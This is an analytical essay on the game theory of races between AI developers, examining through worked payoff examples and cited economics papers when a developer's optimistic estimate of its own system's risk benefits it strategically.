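# Can an optimistic self-assessment of safety pay off strategically in an AI race?

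## The race, the risk estimate and the question

In an AI race, companies or states try to build highly capable AI systems before their rivals do, hoping to gain a commercial, military or political advantage. Many AI researchers, and several heads of the competing companies, think such a system could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, including to its builder. A competitor therefore has reason to fear both losing the race and winning it with a dangerous system. Which fear is stronger depends a good deal on how dangerous the competitor believes its own system is.

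That belief can be mistaken. A developer that underestimates the danger will press on where a better-informed one would hold back, and a rival that foresees this may give way. The developer would then gain something that an accurate estimate could not have given it. But the rival may just as well speed up in response, and underestimating the danger does not reduce it. When, if ever, does an optimistic view of its own safety leave a developer better off? No single published work seems to address the whole question. Economists have studied biased beliefs and bargaining in general, while other researchers have built formal models of AI races, often assuming that both sides see the same risk.

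In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle to a slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

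### Two developers, two actions

A developer is any company or state that builds frontier AI. Two developers each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, either to race (build as fast as possible) or to pause (hold back). A safe win gives the winner a payoff of W and the loser a payoff of −L. A disaster gives both a payoff of −D. W, L and D are positive numbers that measure whatever the developer cares about, such as profit, security or survival.

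A developer's own risk is the probability that its system causes the disaster if the developer wins the race. This probability is q1 when the developer builds alone and q2 when both race. The risk q2 may be higher than q1 because people in a hurry are tempted to skimp on testing.

If both developers pause, each gets 0. If only one races, it is sure to win. It gains W if its system is safe, which has probability 1 − q1, and loses D if there is a disaster, which has probability q1, so its average payoff is (1 − q1)W − q1D. The developer that paused loses L if the system is safe and D if there is a disaster. If both race, each has a one-half chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth (W − L)/2 to each on average, and the probability of disaster is q2.

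| A developer's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −(1 − q1)L − q1D |
| It races | (1 − q1)W − q1D | (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 − q2D |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An action is dominant if it is the best reply to every action the other player might take. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own action. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and a game can have more than one.

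Finding the best replies takes two comparisons, one for each column. Against a rival that has paused, racing beats pausing when (1 − q1)W is greater than q1D. Collecting the q1 terms gives the racing threshold:

q1 < W/(W + D)

With W = 10 and D = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. If its rival pauses, a developer that estimates the risk below 20% races, and one that estimates it above 20% pauses too. L does not appear in the threshold because a developer facing a paused rival cannot lose the race.

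Against a rival that is already racing, the developer should race as well if

(1 − q2)(W − L)/2 + (1 − q1)L > (q2 − q1)D

The left side is the gain from racing in the contest, and the right side is the loss from the extra danger a second racer brings. If a second racer adds no danger, so that q2 equals q1, the right side is zero and racing is always the best reply to racing.

These two comparisons sort the race into the standard games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both pause. In a Stag Hunt, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Chicken, each wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. The figures below are illustrations that set W and L to 10 and D to 40, and nobody has proposed them as estimates.

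| A developer's payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma (q1 = 10%, q2 = 10%) | Stag Hunt (q1 = 30%, q2 = 30%) | Chicken (q1 = 10%, q2 = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| It pauses, rival races | −13 | −19 | −13 |
| Both race | −4 | −12 | −20 |

Economists call racing a strategic complement when one side's speeding up leads the other to speed up, and a strategic substitute when it leads the other to slow down. Racing is a complement in the Stag Hunt and a substitute in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

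If the risk is tiny and the gain from winning is greater than the loss from losing the race, both developers may prefer a race to a mutual pause, so there is no dilemma. If the risk is large and a second racer increases it further, pausing can become the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

### The dispute over which game it is

People who regard racing as unavoidable usually describe a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not they use the name. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and a side that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued in a 2026 social media post that a state can build a nuclear bomb and never fire it, but that for those who fear advanced AI, building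 the system is the same act as firing it. Ash added that a side that abstains has nothing to retaliate with, and concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Both passages appear in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher who rejects them.

Two papers formalize the same view. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring both countries the most growth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the starker argument that one player's waiting does not lower the chance of global catastrophe, so the point at which that player should deploy does not depend on how severe the catastrophe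 would be.

That last argument is correct in the game above if a second racer adds no danger. When the rival races, D then counts equally against racing and pausing, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But this shows only that racing is the best reply to racing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing must also be the best reply to a pause, and D does affect that choice, because two paused developers face no disaster. Much of the case for inevitability treats the first claim as if it proved the second.

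The LessWrong essay centers on this gap. It uses the same risk figure whether one side builds or both do, and derives a crossover at W/(W + D). The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk is below that threshold and a Stag Hunt when it is above. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%. Ash's 50% would be right only if doom were exactly as bad as winning is good. Fear of losing doesn't help Ash's case either, because the crossover doesn't depend on L or the odds of winning. One reader objected in the comments that for an individual leader, a fast victory might mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely, in which case W could rival D. The objection is fair, but it affects only the values put into the formula.

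In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that the race is a Stag Hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They argue that such a race invites a preventive attack by the side that is behind, makes loss of control both more likely and worse, and concentrates power dangerously inside the winning state. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint, but they would still race out of mistrust. In one of the paper's examples, the US sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds one if the US abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it should abstain once it puts the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

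Everything then depends on what each side expects of the other, a point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) stress in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people in all cognitive work.) They reconstruct the pro-racing view as a Prisoner's Dilemma and dispute its payoffs, partly because a winner may not get the domination it hopes for. They take no stand on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but they think no real rival is like that. They also think a state that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to race too.

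Even the best-known Prisoner's Dilemma model of the race produces that game only under some conditions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, exceeds the shared loss c. Otherwise both mutual caution and mutual acceleration are equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. In a version with many rounds, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful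 development brings large benefits in the meantime.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in capability between the two states and fix the risk of a racing winner at 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses in their model can still win, only more slowly and safely. They find four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of this. In Trust both racing and pausing are stable, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard sees its chance and races. For two equal states, with a winner that takes everything and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they plot, their formulas give Preemption until disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Trust then runs to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony lies beyond.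 (The formulas are theirs. The two multiples come from putting those settings into them.)

Chicken matters here because it gives a rival reason to yield, but it is nearly absent from this literature. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to test the safety of AI models, matches brinkmanship with Chicken, but capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt. Abraham and colleagues call Chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. They say it would require the cautious country to be more likely to reach AGI first, and would also require either that reaching it second be worth more than reaching it first or that acceleration be beneficial.

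Their conclusion, though, depends on the assumption, which they list among the model's limits, that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Without it, the game can become Chicken. In the two-developer game with W equal to L, this happens when q1 is below the racing threshold and the second racer adds enough danger, which always requires q2 to be more than twice q1. With W and L at 10, D at 40 and q1 at 10%, q2 has to exceed 32.5%. The same "more than double" condition appears in the RAND model if c can differ between one accelerating country and two. Neither result is in the published papers, but both follow from a line of algebra.

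The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses two players who each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. If two such projects are exactly twice as dangerous as one, each player's dominant strategy is to go ahead when the risk is low or moderate and to abstain when it is high. At moderate risk, this makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the second project adds no danger, high risk produces a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares this to living in a duplex house that may be extremely flammable. Nobody living there alone would light a candle, but someone whose neighbour lights candles anyway might as well enjoy their own. He suspects that the truth lies between the two extremes, which would rule out Chicken.

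However, Conitzer adds up the risks of two separate projects, and competition could also make each project more dangerous than it would be alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, as do Katzke and Futerman. None of these papers measures whether haste more than doubles the risk. The conditions for Chicken therefore seem possible but demanding, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt seem to be more natural starting points.

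Most of the remaining disagreement is about numbers. Fudenberg and Koh, who let firms adjust their speed continuously, find a similar ordering: racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and restraint coexist at intermediate risk, and the pure race is no longer an equilibrium at high risk. But no one knows how high the risk is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Among company heads, according to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero. Plausible thresholds fall well within the range of these estimates, so a modest error in a developer's risk estimate can put it on the wrong side of one.

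### What counts as optimism, and when it pays

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog post based on the work of Roussel and colleagues, points out that developers act on the risk they perceive. Two developers in the same race may therefore believe they are playing different games. Abraham and colleagues assume a shared assessment of the risk and leave differing perceptions to later work, and Roussel and colleagues do much the same.

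Optimism here means estimating one's own risk as lower than the evidence supports. An accurate developer's estimates match the true probabilities. Suppose the true risk is 30% for both developers, whether they race alone or together, with W and L at 10 and D at 40, as in the Stag Hunt column above. An accurate developer's estimate is above the 20% threshold, so it pauses if its rival does. An optimist that estimates its own risk at 10% is below the threshold and expects to gain 5 by racing alone, so it races.

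Several other things can produce the same behaviour and are easy to mistake for optimism. One is actually being safer. A developer whose research has cut its true risk to 10% also races against a paused rival, but it gains 5, whereas the optimist loses 5 on average. A low estimate that the evidence supports is not optimism, even if it alarms outsiders.

Confidence of winning is a belief about speed, not safety. It makes a contested race look better than it is, but it does not move the racing threshold, because a developer whose rival has paused wins anyway. A low opinion of the rival's safety does not move the threshold either, but it makes pausing against a racing rival look worse. If the developer in the example wrongly puts the rival's risk at 60%, its estimated payoff from pausing against a racing rival drops from −19 to −28, while that from racing drops only from −12 to −16.5, since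 its own system might win instead. Such a developer can judge its own system's risk accurately and still race hard against a racing rival. These beliefs may well occur together in practice, but only optimism about its own safety makes a developer race against a paused rival when, given the true risks, it should pause.

A stated belief is what a developer says about its own risk, which may differ from what it actually believes. If a company calls its system safe but its rival does not think the company believes it, the statement gives the rival no reason to expect the company to act differently, and so no reason to change its own behavior.

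Optimism benefits the developer if it raises the developer's true payoff, which is its expected payoff computed with the true risks. This is measured by comparing two races that differ only in whether the developer is optimistic or accurate, with the rival free to respond differently in each. The developer's own optimistic estimate of its payoff does not count. By that estimate, the developer in the example is 5 better off for racing alone, but this figure comes entirely from its error about the risk. Luck does not count either, so a developer that takes a 30% risk of disaster and escapes has still chosen badly if the risk was not worth taking at 30%.

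By this yardstick, optimism can help a developer only by changing what its rival does. Whatever the rival does, an accurate developer already picks the action with the highest true payoff, so an optimist can at most do equally well if the rival's behaviour stays the same. The rival may respond to optimism by giving way in Chicken or by racing in return in a Stag Hunt, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it may not change its behaviour at all. A gain for the developer need not benefit anyone else. If an optimist frightens its rival into pausing and then builds alone at a true risk of 10%, it may gain, but the rival and everyone outside the race also bear that risk.

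## One optimistic developer in three versions of the race

Suppose one developer is optimistic about its own safety and its rival is accurate. The rival knows what the optimist believes, expects it to act on that belief, and chooses its best reply. The examples below use one set of illustrative numbers each for Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. None comes from a published model of the race.

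### Chicken: the rival gives way

Let W be 10, L be 2 and D be 40. A developer that races alone has a 10% risk of causing the disaster. If both race, haste raises the risk to 40%, whoever wins. A developer that races alone gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and the one that paused gets −0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 40 = −5.8. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (10 − 2)/2 − 0.4 × 40 = −13.6.

| A developer's true payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
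|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −5.8 |
| It races | 5 | −13.6 |

Two accurate developers have three equilibria here. In two of them, one developer races and the other pauses, but the payoffs do not determine which one races. The third is a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer races with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between racing and pausing. This reasonably describes two similar developers that cannot tell which of them will pause. If the rival races with probability p, racing is worth 5(1 − p) − 13.6p and pausing is worth −5.8p. The two are equal at p = 5/12.8, or about 0.39. At that probability, each developer's average payoff is −2.27, and both race about 15% of the time.

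Suppose one developer in a contested race underestimates its own risk as x but judges the rival's system correctly. If both race, it expects to win half the time, which by its own estimate is worth 10(1 − x) − 40x, and to lose half the time, which is worth −0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 40 = −17.2. The average is −3.6 − 25x. Pausing while the rival races would give it −5.8, so it prefers to race whenever x is below 2.2/25, or 8.8%. It also prefers to race if the rival pauses, as does any developer that estimates its risk when building alone at below the 20% threshold, so racing is its dominant action. The rival foresees this and pauses, because pausing gives it −5.8 and racing would give it −13.6. The optimist then builds alone, and its true expected payoff is 5.

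Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the optimist gains 7.27 and the rival loses 3.53. The change is small for everyone outside the race. The chance of disaster falls from 10.9% to 10%, because the optimist is certain to race and this rules out a contested race. But if the two would otherwise have agreed to pause, the whole 10% is added risk.

To prefer a contested race to yielding, the optimist has to underestimate its own contested risk by a factor of more than four, since the true figure is 40%. It has to think its system is safer when built in a rush than it really is when built alone. Underestimating both sides' risk leads to the same choice more easily. A developer that doesn't believe haste is dangerous, and so puts both sides' contested risk at 10%, expects −0.4 from a contested race and prefers that to yielding.

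Smaller errors may not help. A developer that puts its contested risk at 15% would still yield to a rival that was certain to race, so all three equilibria remain. In the mixed one, the rival has to race 76% of the time to keep the developer indifferent, and the developer's true payoff falls to −6.29. That figure largely reflects the odd way mixed equilibria respond to changed payoffs, but the gain in the main example depends on an error big enough to make the optimist's choice certain.

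The closest published match is about confidence in winning rather than in safety. In Gannon and Zhang's *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* (2020), two equally able players decide whether to fight over a resource worth R to the winner and r to the loser, with c subtracted from each player's payoff if both fight. Fighting is the dominant action for a player who believes its chance of winning exceeds c/(R − r). With the paper's illustrative values of R = 6, r = 3 and c = 2, that threshold is two-thirds, while the true chance is one-half. An opponent with accurate beliefs who expects such a player to fight backs down and takes 3, leaving the overconfident player with 6. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, prove that every game has a lopsided equilibrium of this kind, in which one player holds a fixed belief and always plays the action it would have chosen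 if it could commit first, while the other has accurate beliefs and plays its best response. The biases in their paper concern the opponent's behavior rather than one's own risk, but they affect the opponent in the same way.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with W and L at 10, D at 40 and both risks at 10%, two developers who assess their risks accurately both race and get −4 each. An optimist also races, because a lower estimate of its own risk makes racing look even better. Its rival still races because racing is its best reply to whatever the optimist does. If the optimist puts its own risk at 2%, it expects −2 but actually gets −4.

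Economists who study biased beliefs find the same thing in general. In *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001), a bias hurts its holder, who no longer plays a true best reply, but it may also help because rivals who recognise it change their behaviour. If everyone has a dominant action, the bias doesn't help, and accurate players prevail in the long run. Heller and Winter show that biased beliefs do not change the possible outcomes if even one player has a dominant action.

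The claim that optimism changes nothing assumes that the optimist is as careful as an accurate developer would be. If it is less careful, each percentage point that optimism adds to its true risk lowers its payoff by 0.25 on average, and the rival concedes nothing in return.

In the Stag Hunt, optimism leaves both developers worse off. With W, L and D unchanged and both risks raised to 30%, two accurate developers that trust each other pause, and each gets 0. If one of them instead puts its own risk at 10%, it prefers to race even when the rival pauses. It also expects −7 from a contested race and −19 from pausing while the rival races, so it races whatever the rival does. The accurate rival would have paused if the optimist had, but now it gets −19 by pausing and −12 by racing, so it races too. Both developers fall from 0 to −12, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%.

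Optimism adds no loss if mistrust would have made two accurate developers race anyway. An estimate of 25% is also too low, but it is above the 20% threshold, so both developers still pause. But the rival doesn't have to be sure that it faces an optimist before it races. Racing becomes its best reply once it thinks the chance that the other side will race is above 5/12, or about 42%.

The developer would do better here if it overestimated its own risk. If it put that risk above 58%, it would pause whatever the rival did. An accurate rival that knew this would pause too, and both would get a payoff of 0 even where mistrust would otherwise have led to a race. Whether a bias toward boldness or caution helps thus depends on how the rival responds to speed. Much the same holds when developers choose a speed rather than one of two actions.

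### When both developers are optimistic

Optimism helped the developer in the Chicken example because only one side was optimistic. If the rival also puts its own contested risk below 8.8%, racing is the dominant strategy for both, and each gets a true payoff of −13.6, the worst in the table.

Heifetz and Spiegel have a useful device for this situation. They imagine a preliminary "types game", in which the players first choose how biased to be, then play the real game with those biases, and at the end receive the true payoffs. The same device applied to the Chicken example, with two accurate developers playing the mixed equilibrium, gives these results:

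| A developer's true payoff | Rival is accurate | Rival is optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | −2.27 | −5.8 |
| It is optimistic | 5 | −13.6 |

A developer's best reply to an accurate rival is to be optimistic, and its best reply to an optimistic rival is to be accurate. The choice of belief is therefore itself a game of Chicken, and who gives way still depends on which developer gets to be the optimist.

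Optimism can matter even if nobody chooses it deliberately. A board can choose a chief executive who is already optimistic, or each developer may happen to be optimistic with some probability. When that probability is 48%, optimistic and accurate beliefs do equally well. Each developer would gain from being the only optimist, but at this probability each averages −3.97, which is worse than the −2.27 each would get if both were accurate. The chance of disaster also rises from 10.9% to about 17%.

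Gannon and Zhang reach a similar result for a whole population. Overconfident players do well while they are rare, but as they multiply, they meet and fight each other more often. The population stabilizes with more than half of its members overconfident. With the illustrative payoffs above, their formula gives a share of between 75% and 86% who always fight, depending on what happens when two less confident players meet. At that point, the average payoff is no higher, and usually lower, than it would be if nobody were confident enough to always fight.

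An experiment with 298 participants, mostly students, found a pattern similar to the one in the table. In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) had pairs answer quiz questions to build up a joint prize, which they then had to split 70–30. Before bargaining, each participant got a private hint, correct three times in four, about whether they had outscored their partner. If both claimed the larger share, they could argue by chat for three minutes, after which the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds. When only one partner was told they had scored higher, that person took home more than the other. Pairs in which both were told they had scored higher lost more of the prize than pairs in which both were told they had scored lower. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because the confident participants had some grounds for their confidence and a failed negotiation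 cost them only a few euros.

Optimism on both sides of a contest can benefit both. *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) models two firms that hire managers and then compete to cut their production costs. The lower-cost firm takes the whole market. A manager who thinks the firm has a head start works less hard, because extra effort seems less likely to decide the outcome. Both firms therefore hire overoptimistic managers, spend less on research, and earn more. Optimism about safety has the opposite effect on effort from optimism about a lead. A developer that is optimistic about safety sees less reason to hold back, so when both sides are optimistic, both speed up.

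### The cost of carelessness

So far the optimist has differed from an accurate developer only in its estimate of the risk. In practice, a developer that thinks its system is safe will probably test it less, delay it less and keep fewer safeguards, which raises its true risk. In the Chicken example, a lone builder with true risk q gets 10 − 50q, so each added percentage point of risk lowers its payoff by half a unit. The risk at which optimism stops paying off depends on what two accurate developers would have done.

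| What two accurate developers would have done | Developer's payoff in that case | Gain from optimism at a true risk of 10% | True risk at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| Both pause | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | −2.27 | 7.27 | about 24.5% |
| It pauses, the rival races | −5.8 | 10.8 | 31.6% |

(Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium in Chicken, so the second row assumes that something else, such as an enforceable agreement, keeps both developers paused.) The rival keeps yielding throughout this range if carelessness adds as many points to the optimist's contested risk as to its risk when building alone.

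Compared with the mixed equilibrium, optimism could more than double the true risk and still leave the developer better off. But if the developer would have been the one to race anyway, any increase in the true risk leaves it worse off. The example doesn't include an estimate of how much carelessness to expect, but a developer that believes its contested risk is under 8.8%, when it is really 40%, would probably take fewer precautions than one that knew the truth. Gannon and Zhang mention a similar case, in which accurate players drive out overconfident ones if the cost of fighting rises with the square of a player's error about its own ability.

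### What the rival has to be like

The gain of 7.27 depends on four premises about the rival:

- It can see that the developer is optimistic.
- It believes that the developer really holds the belief and will act on it.
- It would rather yield than enter a contested race.
- It is not optimistic itself.

A rival can't respond to optimism it can't see. When Gannon and Zhang hide the players' confidence from each other, overconfident players earn the same on average as accurate ones. Hidden overconfidence does help in Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), because the players there follow a rule of thumb and claim the prize if they think they are the stronger. When the prize is large, this rule makes them too cautious, since even a risky claim would be worth making. Overconfidence makes up for that caution, and it takes over the population whenever the prize is worth more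 than one and a half times the damage from a conflict. Underconfidence does better when the prize is worth less than a third of the damage, because the rule then makes players too bold. An accurate developer that weighs the stakes properly would gain nothing from a bias its rival couldn't see. The rival doesn't need a perfect view of the developer's optimism, though, since in the Chicken example it yields once it puts the chance that the developer will race above 39%.

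The rival must also think that the belief will last. Heller and Winter require players to be committed to following their biased beliefs, and opponents to respond to the behaviour those beliefs produce. They suggest that biased sources of information, an ideology or a personality trait such as narcissism could sustain a belief, and that each also gives outsiders some evidence of it. A belief about one's own AI system may be harder to sustain, because the developer keeps testing the system. One alarming result could push its risk estimate above 8.8%, and racing would no longer be dominant. The rival has good reason to point out such results, since in the example it gains 3.53 if the optimist recognises the true risk and the two return to the mixed equilibrium. But the optimist can easily dismiss warnings from a competitor.

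The premise that the rival prefers to yield is the most doubtful of the four. With the other numbers unchanged, it holds only if the contested risk is above 22.3%, more than twice the risk of building alone. It also fails if L exceeds 15, meaning that losing the race is more than one and a half times as bad as winning is good. A company might well consider losing less bad than that, but a government that expects the winner to dominate it might consider losing worse, and would then race against the optimist even at a 40% risk of disaster.

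In most of the race models, a second racer also adds little or no danger, so the rival has little reason to yield. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a laggard adds no danger by racing until it catches up. In their restrained equilibrium, the laggard always races and only the leader pauses. An optimistic leader would give such a laggard no reason to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of two equal states yields to a racing rival only in Safe Harmony, where both would pause anyway.

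However, these models mostly assume that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the possibility that the loser's system can cause it too. In that case, each project adds its own danger, and the rival has more reason to yield. But the rival would have to believe that the loser's system is also dangerous, and even then it could refuse to yield if it had some other reason not to back down.

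The rival, so far assumed to be accurate, may also be optimistic. Developers in a race read much of the same research, hire from the same pool of people and answer to similar investors, so whatever makes one of them optimistic may well affect the others. Developers who think the technology is too dangerous are also less likely to enter the race. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contests in which a player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort, and overconfident players overrate what their own effort achieves. In these contests, more overconfidence always brings in more entrants. It also makes everyone try harder when it is small relative to the number of players, but makes them ease off when it is large.

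The number of rivals also matters for a simpler reason. The optimist needs every rival to be accurate, which becomes less likely as rivals are added. If each of four rivals independently has a one-in-five chance of being optimistic, the chance that none of them is optimistic is only 41%.

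## When a biased belief pays: the general rule

In the examples so far, a developer either raced or paused, so a small error about the risk had no effect unless it moved the developer's estimate across the threshold between the two. Developers also choose how fast to go, such as by deciding how long to test a system before releasing it. If speed can vary continuously, even slight optimism changes behaviour, and there is a fairly general rule for when that optimism benefits the developer.

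### A small error and the rival's reply

Let two developers choose speeds, and let each get the payoff

u_i = x_i(12 − x_i − x_j)

where x_i is its own speed and x_j is its rival's. Economists use this formula for a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much of the same product to sell. Reading x as the speed of AI development is only an illustration. The bracket is what each unit of speed earns, and it shrinks as either developer goes faster.

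Suppose the 12 is a net value: each unit of speed gives the developer an advantage worth 18, minus 6 in expected damage to the developer from its own unsafe system. An optimist that puts the damage at 3 believes the net value is 15. In general, an optimist that underestimates the damage by t believes the net value is 12 + t. On this reading t can't exceed 6, because at t = 6 the developer ignores the danger completely.

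If the rival's speed is x_j, a developer's payoff peaks at a speed of (12 − x_j)/2. Two accurate developers therefore both choose 4, and each gets 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. An optimist believes its best reply is (12 + t − x_j)/2, which is t/2 faster than an accurate developer's best reply to the same rival speed.

If one developer were just optimistic enough to go at 4.1 and its rival stayed at 4, the optimist's true payoff would fall from 16 to 15.99. But an accurate rival that foresees this slows to 3.95, which adds 0.205 and brings the optimist's payoff to 16.195. The gain from the rival slowing down is about twenty times the loss from the optimist's error. Halving the error would roughly halve the gain but reduce the loss to a quarter.

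This happens because an accurate developer starts at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat. Moving a small distance e away from the top reduces its payoff roughly in proportion to e² (a second-order effect), while the rival's slowing increases it roughly in proportion to e (a first-order effect). When e is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss.

A lone optimist's true payoff is 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9, which rises with the error t until t = 3 and then falls.

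| Beliefs | Speeds | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One optimist with t = 3, one accurate | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| One optimist with t = 6, one accurate | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 |
| Both optimistic with t = 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

So a lone optimist gains most by believing the damage is half its true size. If it ignores the damage altogether, it gains nothing, because its payoff is back at 16, while its rival's falls from 16 to 4.

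### Which way the bias should point

Optimism helped in this example because the rival responded to speed by slowing down. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a formula for whether a bias benefits a player in games of this kind. The formula multiplies three signs, which are positive if the rival's action helps the player, if a higher action by one side makes a higher action more attractive to the other, and if the bias raises the player's own action. Each sign is negative in the opposite case. The bias benefits the player if the product is positive.

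In a race, a rival's speed normally hurts a developer, so the developer gains from whichever bias slows its rival. Optimism about safety makes the developer faster. If speeds are strategic substitutes, the rival responds by slowing down, and optimism helps the developer. If they are strategic complements, the rival speeds up too, so optimism backfires and the developer gains instead from pessimism, an estimate of its own risk that is higher than the evidence supports.

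The worked example in the same paper never produces pessimism. Its payoff is the one above with the rival's speed multiplied by a number b, which can be negative. A negative b turns the actions into complements, but it also makes the rival's action helpful, so two signs flip together and optimism wins again. A race in which speed is a complement and still hurts the other side needs a different payoff. One that serves, made up for the purpose, is

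u_i = x_i(4 − x_i + x_j) − 8x_j

Here a faster rival makes a developer's own speed more valuable, as it might if the developer fears falling behind. Each unit of the rival's speed also subtracts 8 from the developer's payoff. Two developers who assess safety accurately again choose a speed of 4, but each now gets a payoff of −16. A bias of t changes the 4 in the bracket to 4 + t.

| Beliefs | Speeds | True payoffs |
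|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 4 and 4 | −16 and −16 |
| One optimist with t = 3, one accurate | 6 and 5 | −22 and −23 |
| One pessimist with t = −3, one accurate | 2 and 3 | −14 and −7 |

The pessimist gains 2 and its accurate rival gains 9. Under substitutes, by contrast, the optimist gains only at its rival's expense, and the rival loses more than the optimist gains.

### When both sides can choose their bias

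The types game from the last section, in which players first pick a bias and then play with it, can be solved for speeds too. In the Cournot version, a developer's best bias is 3 − t_j/4, where t_j is its rival's bias. If the rival is accurate the answer is 3, and if the rival is itself optimistic the answer is a little lower. The two developers settle at t = 2.4, each believing in damage of 3.6 when the truth is 6, and each gets 11.52. (The general formula of Heifetz and colleagues gives the same 2.4 when b is set to 1, although they restrict b to values strictly between −1 and 1.)

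In the Chicken example, the best reply to an optimist was to be accurate. With adjustable speeds, optimism is the better choice whether the rival is accurate or optimistic. An optimistic developer with t = 2.4 gets 17.92 against an accurate rival, compared with 16 if it were accurate itself. Against an equally optimistic rival it gets 11.52, compared with 10.24. The choice of beliefs is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, because these incentives lead both developers to be optimistic and get 11.52 each, when they would each get 16 if both were accurate.

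Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found this pattern in a model of financial trading. Two traders with private information about an asset compete to profit from it. An overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than they would have earned by being rational themselves, because overconfidence works like a commitment to trade heavily. If two investment funds each choose what type of manager to hire, then for some parameter values both hire overconfident managers and end up worse off. However, only trading profits are at stake in this model, and neither fund's aggression risks destroying the other fund or the market.

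Under complements, the arms race in beliefs pushes both developers toward pessimism. In the made-up example above, they settle at t = −4, where both stop completely and each gets 0 instead of −16. A developer that returned to accurate beliefs while its rival stayed pessimistic would get about −3.6, so neither has a reason to correct its error.

### How general the result is

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a much broader theorem. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions in how a player sees its own payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player if the opponent is undistorted. The proof uses the argument about first- and second-order effects. A slight change in the player's own behavior has no first-order effect on its payoff, because the player starts from its best reply, but the opponent's reaction does have one,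 except in rare cases.

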